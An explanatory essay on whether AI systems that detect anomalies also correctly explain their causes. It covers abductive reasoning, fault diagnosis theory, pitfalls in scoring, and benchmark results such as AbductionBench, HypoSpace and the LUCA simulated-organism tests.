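# Do AI systems that correctly detect anomalies also explain them correctly?

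## Detecting an anomaly and explaining it are different tasks

Anomaly detection means noticing that something is abnormal, such as a shadow on a scan, a reading that no working instrument should give, or a burst of errors on a server. Explanation, which doctors and engineers usually call diagnosis, means saying what caused it. AI systems attempt both. Some are small statistical models that monitor one sensor. Others are large language models, the text-generating systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, which can search logs, query a database and write up a probable cause. A system can detect anomalies well but explain them badly, and few studies score both tasks on the same cases.

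An AI system can detect an anomaly and still get its cause wrong, as Claude did with a recurring fault at Anthropic, the company that makes it. Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude online, described the fault to software engineers in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026. While Claude answers a prompt, the servers keep intermediate results for each word in the key-value cache so that they do not have to compute them again. If the servers lose the cache, they must process a great many prompts from the start. On the monitoring graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both lines drop together. Whenever Palcuie showed Claude such a graph and asked what had happened, Claude answered that request volume had gone up, that this was a capacity problem, and that the remedy was more servers. Claude was right that requests had gone up, but the lost cache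 had caused the increase, and adding servers does not restore a cache. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. Palcuie said that a note in Claude's standing instructions dealt with this one fault, but that Claude still confused correlation with cause in the "other 99 situations".

This is one engineer's account of the Claude models in use up to early 2026. It is evidence only about explanation, because the graph Palcuie gave Claude already showed the problem clearly. In the same talk, Palcuie described a case in which Claude did find the cause. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced server errors to requests that each carried exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them and about 4,000 accounts created in the same pattern, and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as a software bug and stopped investigating.

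An anomaly is an observation that departs from the accepted model's predictions or from the system's normal behaviour. Detection means correctly saying that an anomaly is present, without saying why. The root cause is the fault that produces the other abnormal signs. In the first story, the root cause is the lost cache. Claude mistook one of its effects, the surge of requests, for the cause.

The fraud case is harder to classify because the cause could be either the bug that 22 images set off or the people who sent them. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) says that people often ask for an explanation in the form "why this rather than that?", and that a good answer names whatever made the difference. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer went up rather than down, but not why it went up rather than breaking the glass. Similarly, the 22 images explain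 why these requests failed rather than others, and the fraudulent accounts explain why they failed that night rather than the week before, when the same code was already running. For scoring, then, an explanation is correct if the cause it states matches the true one at the level of detail the test requires, and two tests can require different levels for the same event.

### Forming a hypothesis and choosing one

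The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for reasoning from an effect to a hypothetical cause (*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, 2025). *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as observing a fact C, noting that C would be true if A were true, and concluding that there is reason to believe A. Peirce called C a "surprising" fact, which makes it very nearly an anomaly. The pattern is not a valid deduction because, as *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it affirms the consequent. Rain would wet a lawn, for example, but the lawn may be wet because a neighbour has been running a sprinkler.

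A already appears in the second line, so someone had to think of it before the argument could start. Peirce was interested in that earlier step, and called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Most later philosophers have been interested in choosing among ideas already proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) separates abduction as generating hypotheses from abduction as justifying them. The second is usually called "inference to the best explanation", a term Gilbert Harman made popular in 1965. Lipton's fuller version is to infer the best of the available competing explanations, provided it is good enough.

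The "best" explanation can mean two things. Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. To say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely right but explains almost nothing. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, favouring hypotheses that are simple, precise, broad in scope and specific about mechanism. That guide may not be reliable. The encyclopedia cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. People may also overrate an explanation as simple as "too many requests, too few servers".

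Researchers who test language models on abduction do not all test the same part of it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, treats abduction as a two-stage process and finds that some test designers ask the model for an open-ended hypothesis, while others ask it to pick one from a list. The survey also reports directly conflicting assessments of how well models perform. One earlier review ranks abduction as the easiest of the three main kinds of reasoning for language models (the others are deduction and induction), while another assessment finds that models struggle with abduction and do well at deduction. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tasks, because picking the best explanation from a list that contains the correct one is much easier than coming up with it.

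The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this gap to object to the whole form of inference. The textbook rule is to infer that the candidate explanation that best explains the evidence is true. But the rule only compares the available candidates, so if nobody has thought of the true cause, it selects what van Fraassen in 1989 called "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, argued in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally the true one, that would not be enough to justify the rule, because people choose among the explanations they have actually come up with.

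One reply, Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection defeats only poorly formulated versions of the rule. Another adds a catch-all candidate, "none of the above", so that the list must contain the truth, but as the encyclopedia points out, this candidate makes no specific predictions and so explains almost nothing. Lipton and Alan Musgrave require the best explanation to also be good enough, though there is no settled criterion for that. Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion to say only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. His version seems the most useful for a machine that names causes, since the machine can usually support the claim that one cause fits best among those it considered, though the true cause may still be missing from the list.

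The objection affects how to interpret test scores. A multiple-choice question always includes the true cause, so the system cannot be choosing from a bad lot. A wrong answer there means the system chose badly, but a right answer doesn't show that it would have thought of the cause unprompted. On an open question, a wrong answer may mean that the system never thought of the true cause, or that it did and chose another. After Palcuie's note to Claude added the lost cache to the possible causes, Claude handled that fault, which hints that it had not considered the hypothesis before. This evidence is weak, because the note may simply have given Claude the answer.

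### A model of the normal is enough for an alarm

Detection and explanation also draw on different knowledge. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a doctoral thesis on weather sensors, gives a simple example. A normal rain gauge collects between 0 and 0.4 inches in five minutes, so a negative reading can trigger an alarm even if nobody knows what breaks rain gauges. In this approach, called consistency-based diagnosis, the engineer models only correct behaviour and treats any contradiction of that model as a sign of a fault. It can therefore catch faults that nobody foresaw.

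Identifying a fault requires more than detecting an anomaly. The abductive approach, as Tematelewo calls it, needs a model of normal behaviour plus a model of what the system would produce under each possible fault and each combination of faults. Doctors have similar knowledge of which symptoms each disease tends to cause. Such fault models take a long time to build, and a system that relies on them cannot diagnose a fault missing from its library, which is another instance of the bad lot problem.

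An engineer can narrow down where a fault is using only a description of how every component normally behaves and a set of observations that contradict it. A set of components counts as a diagnosis if the contradiction disappears when the engineer assumes that exactly those components are faulty and the rest are working. Tematelewo notes two awkward consequences of this definition: several different sets may remove the same contradiction, and assuming that every component is faulty always removes it. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a small circuit in which blaming one gate restores consistency, and so does blaming every gate. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set, but this preference for simplicity isn't based on any evidence from the circuit.

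The definition also doesn't require that the supposed fault would have produced the observations. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation"*, criticized the General Diagnostic Engine, an early program of this kind, for this because it had no knowledge of how components behave when they fail. They added fault models so that their version could check whether a component's failure would explain the observations and reject implausible diagnoses. Claude's capacity theory would pass a check for consistency alone, since a shortage of servers is consistent with errors at a time of high demand. A fuller check would also examine how a lost cache would affect the same graph.

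Detection is still difficult. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Probabilistic detectors flag readings that are improbable under the normal model, so they miss a broken gauge whose readings look ordinary and raise false alarms about a working gauge in unusual weather. The remedy is to compare a gauge with its neighbours, but an inconsistent reading then shows only that some gauge in the group is faulty, not which one.

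Scientists also detect anomalies that they cannot explain. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* divides discoveries into those that reveal a gap in existing knowledge, by finding something it cannot accommodate, and those that bridge a gap already known. Its main example of revealing a gap is the discovery of the pulsar. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on the chart from a new radio telescope. She had a good sense of how the rest of the sky looked on that chart, but she could not explain the scruff or tell whether it conflicted with any astrophysical model. Antony Hewish and others then worked out that the source was a new kind of object.

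Duede and Friedman count both as real discoveries and argue that AI systems can make them. But their two AI examples, a packing algorithm that a language model helped to evolve and an imagined future version of the protein-structure program AlphaFold, solve problems that people had already specified. Neither begins with a machine detecting an anomaly. In discovering Neptune, people both detected an anomaly and explained it correctly. Astronomers saw that Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately proposed an unseen planet as the cause, and observers soon found it.

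### Causes that the evidence cannot separate

Sometimes an explanation is wrong even though nobody made a mistake, because the observations fit two causes equally well. For example, a hypothetical test might fire 1% of the time in a healthy system and 90% of the time under either of two faults. The test is 90 times as likely to fire under either fault as in a healthy system, so the alarm is well founded. But it is equally likely to fire under both faults, so the result can't help distinguish them, and the only remaining guide is how common each fault is. If one is nine times as common as the other, a system that always names the more common fault will be right nine times in ten, but wrong every time the rarer one occurs.

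A cause is identifiable if the available observations and experiments can distinguish it from every rival. Two different faults can trip the same test, so *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measures detectability and isolability separately. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If p₀ is the distribution of test results in a healthy system and pᵢ is the distribution under fault i, then the detectability of fault i is D(pᵢ ‖ p₀). Its isolability is the sum of D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) over every other fault j. A fault can therefore have high detectability and an isolability close to zero.

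However, the sum can be large even when one rival fault produces the same readings as fault i, as long as the other rivals look very different. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) uses the smallest separation between the true fault and any rival, which is safer. If that separation is zero, the set of hypotheses is "fundamentally limited" for the given sequence of actions and period of observation. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses logic to reach the same limit. When two sets of failures can produce the same pattern of test results, no one can tell from the pattern which set occurred.

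Srivastava and colleagues give an algebraic example. Suppose that data on x, z, a and b obey the equation b²x² = az², and that the accepted but incomplete theory is x² = ay², where y has not been measured. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a(b²y² − z²) = 0, so the missing piece of the theory could be a = 0, z = by or z = −by. Each would complete the theory and account for the data. Checking the measured values of a can rule out a = 0, but someone would have to measure y to distinguish z = by from z = −by.

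Measuring y would supply discriminating evidence, a result that differs depending on which of two rival causes is the true one. More data of the kind already collected may not help. Lipton gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment, all of which were compatible with the deaths. But almost all the cases were in one of two maternity wards, which ruled out any cause the wards shared. Medical students examined women only in the affected ward, and they came there straight from autopsies. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the women in that ward stopped catching the fever. For Palcuie's graph, a count of new prompts from customers would presumably distinguish a real surge from a lost cache, since only the surge would necessarily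 raise it.

A system that can act may gather such evidence itself. Han and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that navigates by camera near an asteroid, with three possible faults: unwanted rotation, a damaged lens, and a view with too little in it to track. Their diagnostic program, which is not a language model, could turn the craft in whatever way would best separate the hypotheses. Choosing movements this way did not help with severe faults, which every method they compared identified within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only their program identified all three correctly, while methods that watched passively or moved at random did not.

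### Counting correct explanations

The natural score for how well a system explains the anomalies it detects is conditional explanation accuracy, the fraction of correctly detected anomalies that it also explains correctly. Users can use it to judge how far to trust the explanation that comes with an alarm.

It can also badly mislead someone who uses it to compare two systems. For example, in an invented set of 100 anomalies, System A detects 95 and System B detects only the 50 easiest.

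| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies present | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly detected | 95 | 50 |
| Detected and correctly explained | 45 | 40 |
| Conditional explanation accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Correct explanations as a share of all anomalies | 45% | 40% |

B has a much higher ratio than A but fewer correct explanations. Its ratio is higher because each system is scored only on the anomalies it detected, and B detected only easy ones. Suppose A does as well as B on the 50 easiest anomalies, correctly explaining 40, and also explains 5 of the 45 harder ones that B missed. Including those harder cases lowers A's ratio from 80% to 47%, even though it explained more anomalies than B. The ratio should therefore appear alongside the numbers of detections and correct explanations. If both systems were given the same cases, comparing them on the anomalies that both detected is fairer still.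 False alarms need a separate count, since a system that flags everything will detect all 100 anomalies.

Measuring how often a system correctly explains the anomalies it detects requires scoring detection and explanation on the same cases. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a test close to this on two open-weight language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers added a pattern of numbers representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, which had none. When the pattern was injected at layer 30, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of the usable trials and named the right concept in 12.9%, or about 41% of the trials in which it reported one. The wrong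 guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

A further experiment suggests that the two abilities are separate. Lederman and Mahowald placed the concept word in the conversation beforehand, which raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4. The study is limited as evidence about diagnosis because naming an injected concept is different from naming a cause, and the injection itself pushes the model's words towards the right answer. At many layers, the models were also just as likely to say yes when asked about a different model, so part of the detection there may reflect a general tendency to say yes.

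Most tests of explanation instead give the system an anomaly, tell it that something is wrong, and score only the cause it names. Palcuie's graph was an informal test of this kind, though Palcuie complained that some benchmarks for incident response present a pre-packaged problem in a clean prompt, unlike what an engineer faces at three in the morning. Tests are designed this way for a good reason, which is that they need an answer key. Someone who hides a fault in a simulated gene network knows the right explanation, whereas the right explanation for a disputed finding about an enzyme is still unsettled. But the resulting score differs from conditional explanation accuracy because it includes anomalies the system would have missed on its own, and because the prompt has already ruled out the answer that nothing is wrong. If System B were given all 100 anomalies, it would have to explain the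 50 it missed, and we can't infer from its 80% accuracy on the ones it detected how well it would do.

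## Written tests that supply the anomaly and ask for its cause

A written test describes an anomaly and scores the system's explanation of its cause, so it doesn't measure detection. Supplying the anomaly makes the task easier. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that reviewing a physics paper is much harder for a system than finding an error it has been told is there.

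Written tests have the advantage of being easy to control. A researcher can present the same case with and without a list of possible causes, or reveal the evidence one piece at a time, and see how the answers change.

Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, put 27 existing datasets through one such procedure and published the results in November 2026. They sorted the tasks along three axes:

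- **Hypothesis:** the model either selects an explanation from a list or generates its own, a distinction the group took from its earlier survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*.
- **Domain:** there are ten, including healthcare, everyday common sense, detective stories, formal logic, computing systems and cybersecurity.
- **Evidence:** in 21 datasets the model gets all the evidence at once, in one it gets the evidence in a fixed order, and in five it must ask for what it wants to know.

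The eight language models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. All are weaker than the best models of December 2026, and the smallest are very weak. Each dataset contributed 50 cases, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Selecting an explanation and generating one

ART, a dataset of short everyday stories, asks models to explain what happened between two events. In one story, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off work, and the couple later has a relaxing evening on the couch. In the selection task, the model chooses whether they spent the day cycling at the lake or had no time to do anything. In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation. A quiet evening after a day off is hardly surprising, so this story doesn't really contain an anomaly. The same is true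 of many tests of abduction, so they are weaker evidence about explaining anomalies than about explaining in general.

Models did much better at selecting than at generating. On average, they chose the right ART explanation 84.5% of the time but generated one that matched the reference answer only 38.2% of the time. On e-CARE, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, the averages were 82.8% for selecting and 47.5% for generating. Jev, a commercial decision program that returns a choice and cannot write an explanation, scored 86.7% on the ART selection task.

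Guessing accounts for part of the gap, because a model that guesses between two options will score 50% on average. If a model can answer a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 84.5% means k is 69%. The same correction lowers the e-CARE score to 66%. Both are still well above the scores for generating answers.

Another part may come from the answer key. The couple could also have spent the holiday hiking or painting a bedroom, and either would explain an evening on the couch. But Salimi and colleagues instructed the language model that graded the answers to give zero to any explanation whose cause differed from the reference. The 38.2% is therefore the share of explanations that matched the key, and the share of good explanations is probably higher. The e-CARE comparison has a further problem, because in the original dataset's generation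 task, models receive both a cause and its effect and have to explain why one leads to the other, which is different from finding the cause.

Medical diagnosis allows a cleaner comparison, since the writer of a case usually has one disease in mind. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,035 cases with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with the options and 57.0% without them, and every model did worse without them on all five sets of cases. Most of the models were small, but a stronger one, GPT-5-mini, also dropped from 100% to 84.8% on a set of 99 skin disease cases. So roughly a quarter of the correct multiple-choice answers depended on the true cause being listed.

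AbductionBench has its own medical cases and a set of computer faults. The table gives the average over all eight models and the best single result.

| Dataset | Task | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | Diagnose from a complete written case | 37.8% | 66.0% |
| VivaBench | Ask for findings, then diagnose | 34.2% | 58.0% |
| MedQDx | Ask for findings, then diagnose | 28.8% | 40.0% |
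| Med-Inquire | Ask for findings, then diagnose | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Investigate a cloud computing fault | 2.8% | 10.0% |

Cloud-OpsBench counts an answer only if both the type of fault and the faulty component are right, and four of the eight models never got both right. The low scores on the last four rows suggest that gathering evidence is harder than reading it, but the comparison isn't fair because the cases differ from row to row. Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for the interactive tasks, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't, and used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, as the patient or examiner in the three medical tasks.

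### Long reasoning, late evidence and first questions

On the datasets that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues ran each model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking it to write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning helped a lot when the answer followed from a chain of premises. On one logic dataset, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. But reasoning first often lowered scores when the model had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7% to 64.7% when it had to propose mechanisms in materials science.

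Longer reasoning mostly went with lower accuracy. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. The largest Gemma model's accuracy first rose, from 18.4% at one step to 78.6% at six. These results don't show that shortening the reasoning would improve the answers, because a hard case can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. The decline also appeared among inputs of similar length, but stories of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

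A model's written reasoning can help show whether a wrong answer came from never considering the true explanation or from considering it and failing to choose it. In one detective puzzle, a shopper is stabbed in a department-store fitting room. GPT-5.6-Luna worked through the salesman's timeline, called the actual murderer "a likely suspect", and then named a different customer. However, the written reasoning may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. In another story, Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right murderer after a final step that considered only the wrong suspect.

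In AthenaBench, the model sees evidence in a fixed order and must name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, techniques and known incidents. The model sees about four at a time and names a group after each batch. In 78.5% of 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Most of the first answers were wrong, but only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong.

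Direct counts show that the models rarely revised their explanations, but the reason is less clear. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. But a model that knows too little about the group responsible would also have no reason to switch to it. The researchers did not run the same cases with all the evidence supplied at once, which would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

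Models do change their answers in response to other people's opinions. After a model had given its diagnosis, Fang and colleagues told it that other people favoured a particular wrong disease, and added no new findings. On medical exam cases, average accuracy ended at 51.5% when the wrong opinion came from untrained neighbours and 29.8% when it came from experienced clinicians. In a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, the gap was smaller, at 71.8% against 64.9%. The two studies suggest that a changed answer is a poor sign that a model is weighing the evidence, but they used different models, so they don't prove that any one model ignores evidence and follows opinion.

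On the interactive tasks, a judge model rated 35% of first questions or actions as relevant to the true answer. Runs that began with a relevant one ended with a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. This too is an association, since a model that already understands the case will both ask better questions and diagnose better. The share of relevant actions fell as the runs went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, partly because the later steps come only from runs that were still unfinished, which tend to be the harder ones.

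### When several explanations fit

All of these tests compare the answer with a fixed key. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the model to find every hypothesis that fits the data. In one of its three tasks, the model sees a grid of stacked blocks from above and must work out how they might be arranged. If three squares are occupied and each stack has one to three blocks, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view equally well. In the second task, the model must find the causal networks that would explain the effects of disturbing each part of a system, and in the third, the logical rules that would explain how a trait passes from parents to offspring.

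A single reference answer would work badly here. If the key held one of the 27 arrangements, a model that picked evenly among them would match it less than 4% of the time, without ever contradicting the evidence. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having a program list every valid hypothesis in advance. They then report three scores:

- **Validity** is the share of the model's proposals that fit all the observations.
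- **Uniqueness** is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal.
- **Recovery** is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of valid hypotheses that exist.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, all from 2025, did almost perfectly on the block and network tasks when there were few valid hypotheses. The researchers then raised the number of valid hypotheses to 160 for the networks and 125 for the blocks, and let the models make as many proposals as there were hypotheses. Every proposal was still valid, so all three models would have received full marks on a test that required only one valid explanation. But they repeated themselves, and the share of valid hypotheses they found fell to between 58% and 79%.

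The model is much more likely to generate some hypotheses than others. If a hypothesis has probability p of appearing on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and N = 160, that is about 15%. Tripling the number of tries on the hardest inheritance problems raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by 1.8 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9, although more tries should help in theory.

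The models mostly missed the complicated hypotheses. In one comparison on the inheritance task, GPT-5 found 61.2% of the valid rules with three or fewer logical operators, and none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three. When Chen and colleagues asked for rules of each complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17.2% of the complicated ones and three other models found 3.4%. These omissions, which a program can count, are an example of van Fraassen's bad lot problem. The true cause may be missing from the candidates a model considers, and it is most likely to be missing when it is complicated.

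When several explanations fit the same results, the remedy is evidence that rules some of them out, and the study has a real example. For six yeast genes, the researchers counted how many logical rules fit the results of deleting genes singly and in pairs. Each added result eliminated some rules, but the result for one pair, whose joint deletion kills the cell, eliminated far more than any other.

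### Grading a cause written in free text

Grading thousands of written explanations by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a second language model as the judge. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it is given the right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematics problems, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it compared them with one. On science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the mistakes strong judges made without a reference were accepting wrong answers.

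Causal explanations may be especially easy to accept. *CLEAR-3K* tested 21 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on whether one statement explains another or is merely about the same subject. The models often confused the two, and the larger ones tended to accept too many explanations. A judge without a reference answer could therefore accept a wrong cause because it is on topic.

Giving the judge a reference answer does not guarantee correct grading. Chandak and colleagues got near-human agreement only on questions with a single correct answer, and had to drop more than half of their questions because they were too vague without the options. Agreement is lower in medicine. Across 13 studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In ROUNDS, two physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that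 the judge accepted, so the 57.0% for diagnosis without options may be too high. Salimi and colleagues read samples of their judge's decisions but did not measure its accuracy systematically, so small differences between the models' generation scores mean little.

Some of the disagreement is among the experts themselves, which limits how reliable a judge compared with them can be. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the diagnosis scores from a jury of language models had a correlation of 0.68 with those from the original expert panels. When a second human panel re-scored 30 of the cases, its correlation with the original scores was only 0.40.

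The level of detail a judge requires matters as much as the choice of judge. The AbductionBench judge accepts answers at "differing levels of detail" if they identify the same underlying cause, so it must decide whether "a network problem" is the same cause as "a misconfigured router". Vague answers are an easy way to pass. Abram proposes penalising them, since a system that suggests "consider the noisy case" as a next step for every physics paper would otherwise score well. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether judges wrongly accept vague answers or several answers given at once.

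A related mistake is to stop too early in the causal chain. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition on finding the causes of real-world events, which was 95% accurate. It also compares the errors of 14 models, which shared a preference for the most immediate cause, incomplete causal chains, and whatever stood out most. Claude's explanation of the lost cache at Anthropic also stopped too early. A lenient judge might accept an immediate cause, so a test of root causes should state how far back the answer must go.

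Partial credit helps when a case has several causes. *EarlyDx* (2026) scores lists of emergency-department diagnoses by pairing predicted diagnoses with true ones. Precision is the share of predictions that are paired, and recall is the share of true diagnoses that are paired. If a patient has four conditions and the system lists five, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and their usual combined score, F1, is 67%. All-or-nothing scoring would give zero. The pairing seems fairly stable, since a second judge counted the same number of matches in 89.7% of cases. But partial credit weights every item equally, so a system that lists three consequences of a fault and misses the root cause can outscore one that names only the root cause.

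Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these difficulties, but models can guess the right answer more often than the number of options suggests. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on a general-knowledge test with ten options, where chance is 10%, and 83% on another with two. The wrong options evidently look different from the right ones. Neither test measured abduction, and a model that sees the question may not use such clues. But if ART's options contain similar clues and a model uses them, its score is still too high after the correction for blind guessing.

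### Cases the model has already seen

A model may also know the answer because it has already read the case. AbductionBench uses only publicly released datasets, some of them several years old, so the models it tests could have seen many of the items during training. An agent that can search the web may find the answer during the test. Abram argues that using cases newer than the model's training cutoff is not enough, since the main facts of a paper may already have appeared in lecture slides, recorded talks and Reddit posts. Very recent cases also make scores harder to compare over time, because a change from one month to the next may reflect a change in the cases.

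Taking the answer key from published work can also penalise a system for being right. If a system told to reproduce a paper's result finds a mistake in the paper and gets a different answer, an automatic grader will mark it wrong. Unsolved problems avoid contamination but have no answer key.

Abram prefers to build the problem around an answer that the researcher already knows but the system can't easily look up. For example, a researcher might take a physical model whose behaviour is well understood, rewrite its equations in an unfamiliar form, and ask the system to work out that behaviour.

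## Experiments on simulated systems with a hidden fault

A simulated system with a hidden fault meets Abram's requirement. The researcher can also rerun the simulation with a different fault, or try an experiment that the AI model never ran, to work out what the model should have inferred from each result. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulation to study why language models often repair a broken system without identifying what broke it.

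Their simulation, LUCA, generates imaginary organisms. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on some of the genes, and three measurable traits. The activity of gene i, written sᵢ, lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator updates it by this rule:

sᵢ ← σ(β(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + εᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the influence of gene j on gene i, positive if j activates i and negative if j inhibits it. The term cᵢ is the sum of the active signals acting on gene i, and bᵢ is the gene's own bias. The function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how steep σ is, and εᵢ is a little random noise. The simulator repeats the update until the activities settle, so a change to one gene spreads through the network.

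Each diseased organism has one fault, which is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on. The agent, a language model that runs experiments and reads the results, never sees the network. It can block, reduce or boost a gene, or switch on a signal, and then read the three traits. It can run 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with 11 left over. The genes have invented names such as G008, so the agent can't rely on remembered biology.

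The agent must submit its diagnosis before it can test a repair, and it can't change the diagnosis afterwards. Otherwise it could try repairs until one worked and then name whatever it had just adjusted as the fault, and the two scores would no longer be separate.

LUCA's scores measure explanation and repair but not detection, because the anomaly is supplied. The prompt describes the organism as diseased with a single malfunction, and the first readout marks the traits outside their healthy range.

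### Repair without diagnosis

Every model scored higher on repair than on diagnosis. The table gives results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty. The diagnosis score includes half credit for naming the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault. The repair score is the share of abnormal traits that the agent returned to the healthy range.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
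| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| CausalSweep (program) | 10% | 65% |
| Heuristic (program) | 10% | 70% |
| Random (program) | 7.5% | 20% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

With only 20 organisms, the margins of error are wide, about 24 points either way for Opus's diagnosis score. The gap is clear for the two Claude models, Qwen and DeepSeek. For GPT-4o it means nothing, since doing nothing scored 15%. (Doing nothing sometimes works because in three organisms the abnormal trait is so close to healthy that noise can carry it across the line.)

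*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the simulation itself, reproduces a session in which a wrong diagnosis led to a good repair. Claude Opus 4.6 first blocked genes in groups of five, found that two of the groups affected the abnormal trait, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that G012 was stuck high. It blocked G012, and every trait returned to its healthy range. But the actual fault was that G018 was stuck low. Each trait depends on several genes, so a change to one can cancel the effect of a fault in another. A test that scored only the repair would have counted this session as a complete success.

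### Too few experiments, or unused evidence?

The agents may have made wrong diagnoses because they ran too few experiments. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, with GPT-4o averaging 7.4 per session and Opus 24.1, but this may only reflect that Opus is a better model. Gogleva and colleagues also compared sessions run by the same model. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median had a diagnosis rate of 26%, and those with fewer had 29%. This comparison covered 420 sessions on 60 organisms, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty. It doesn't quite rule out a benefit from more experiments, because agents may run more of them on harder organisms, which would hide the benefit.

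The cause was identifiable with the available experiments in 53 of the 60 organisms. To determine this, the researchers simulated every possible fault and every permitted experiment in each organism. They counted a fault as a rival to the true one if it would produce the same starting traits to within 0.10. An experiment could rule out a rival if at least one trait would differ by more than 0.10 between the two faults. The true fault had no rival in 14 organisms, had only rivals that experiments could rule out in 39, and had at least one rival that no experiment could rule out in 7.

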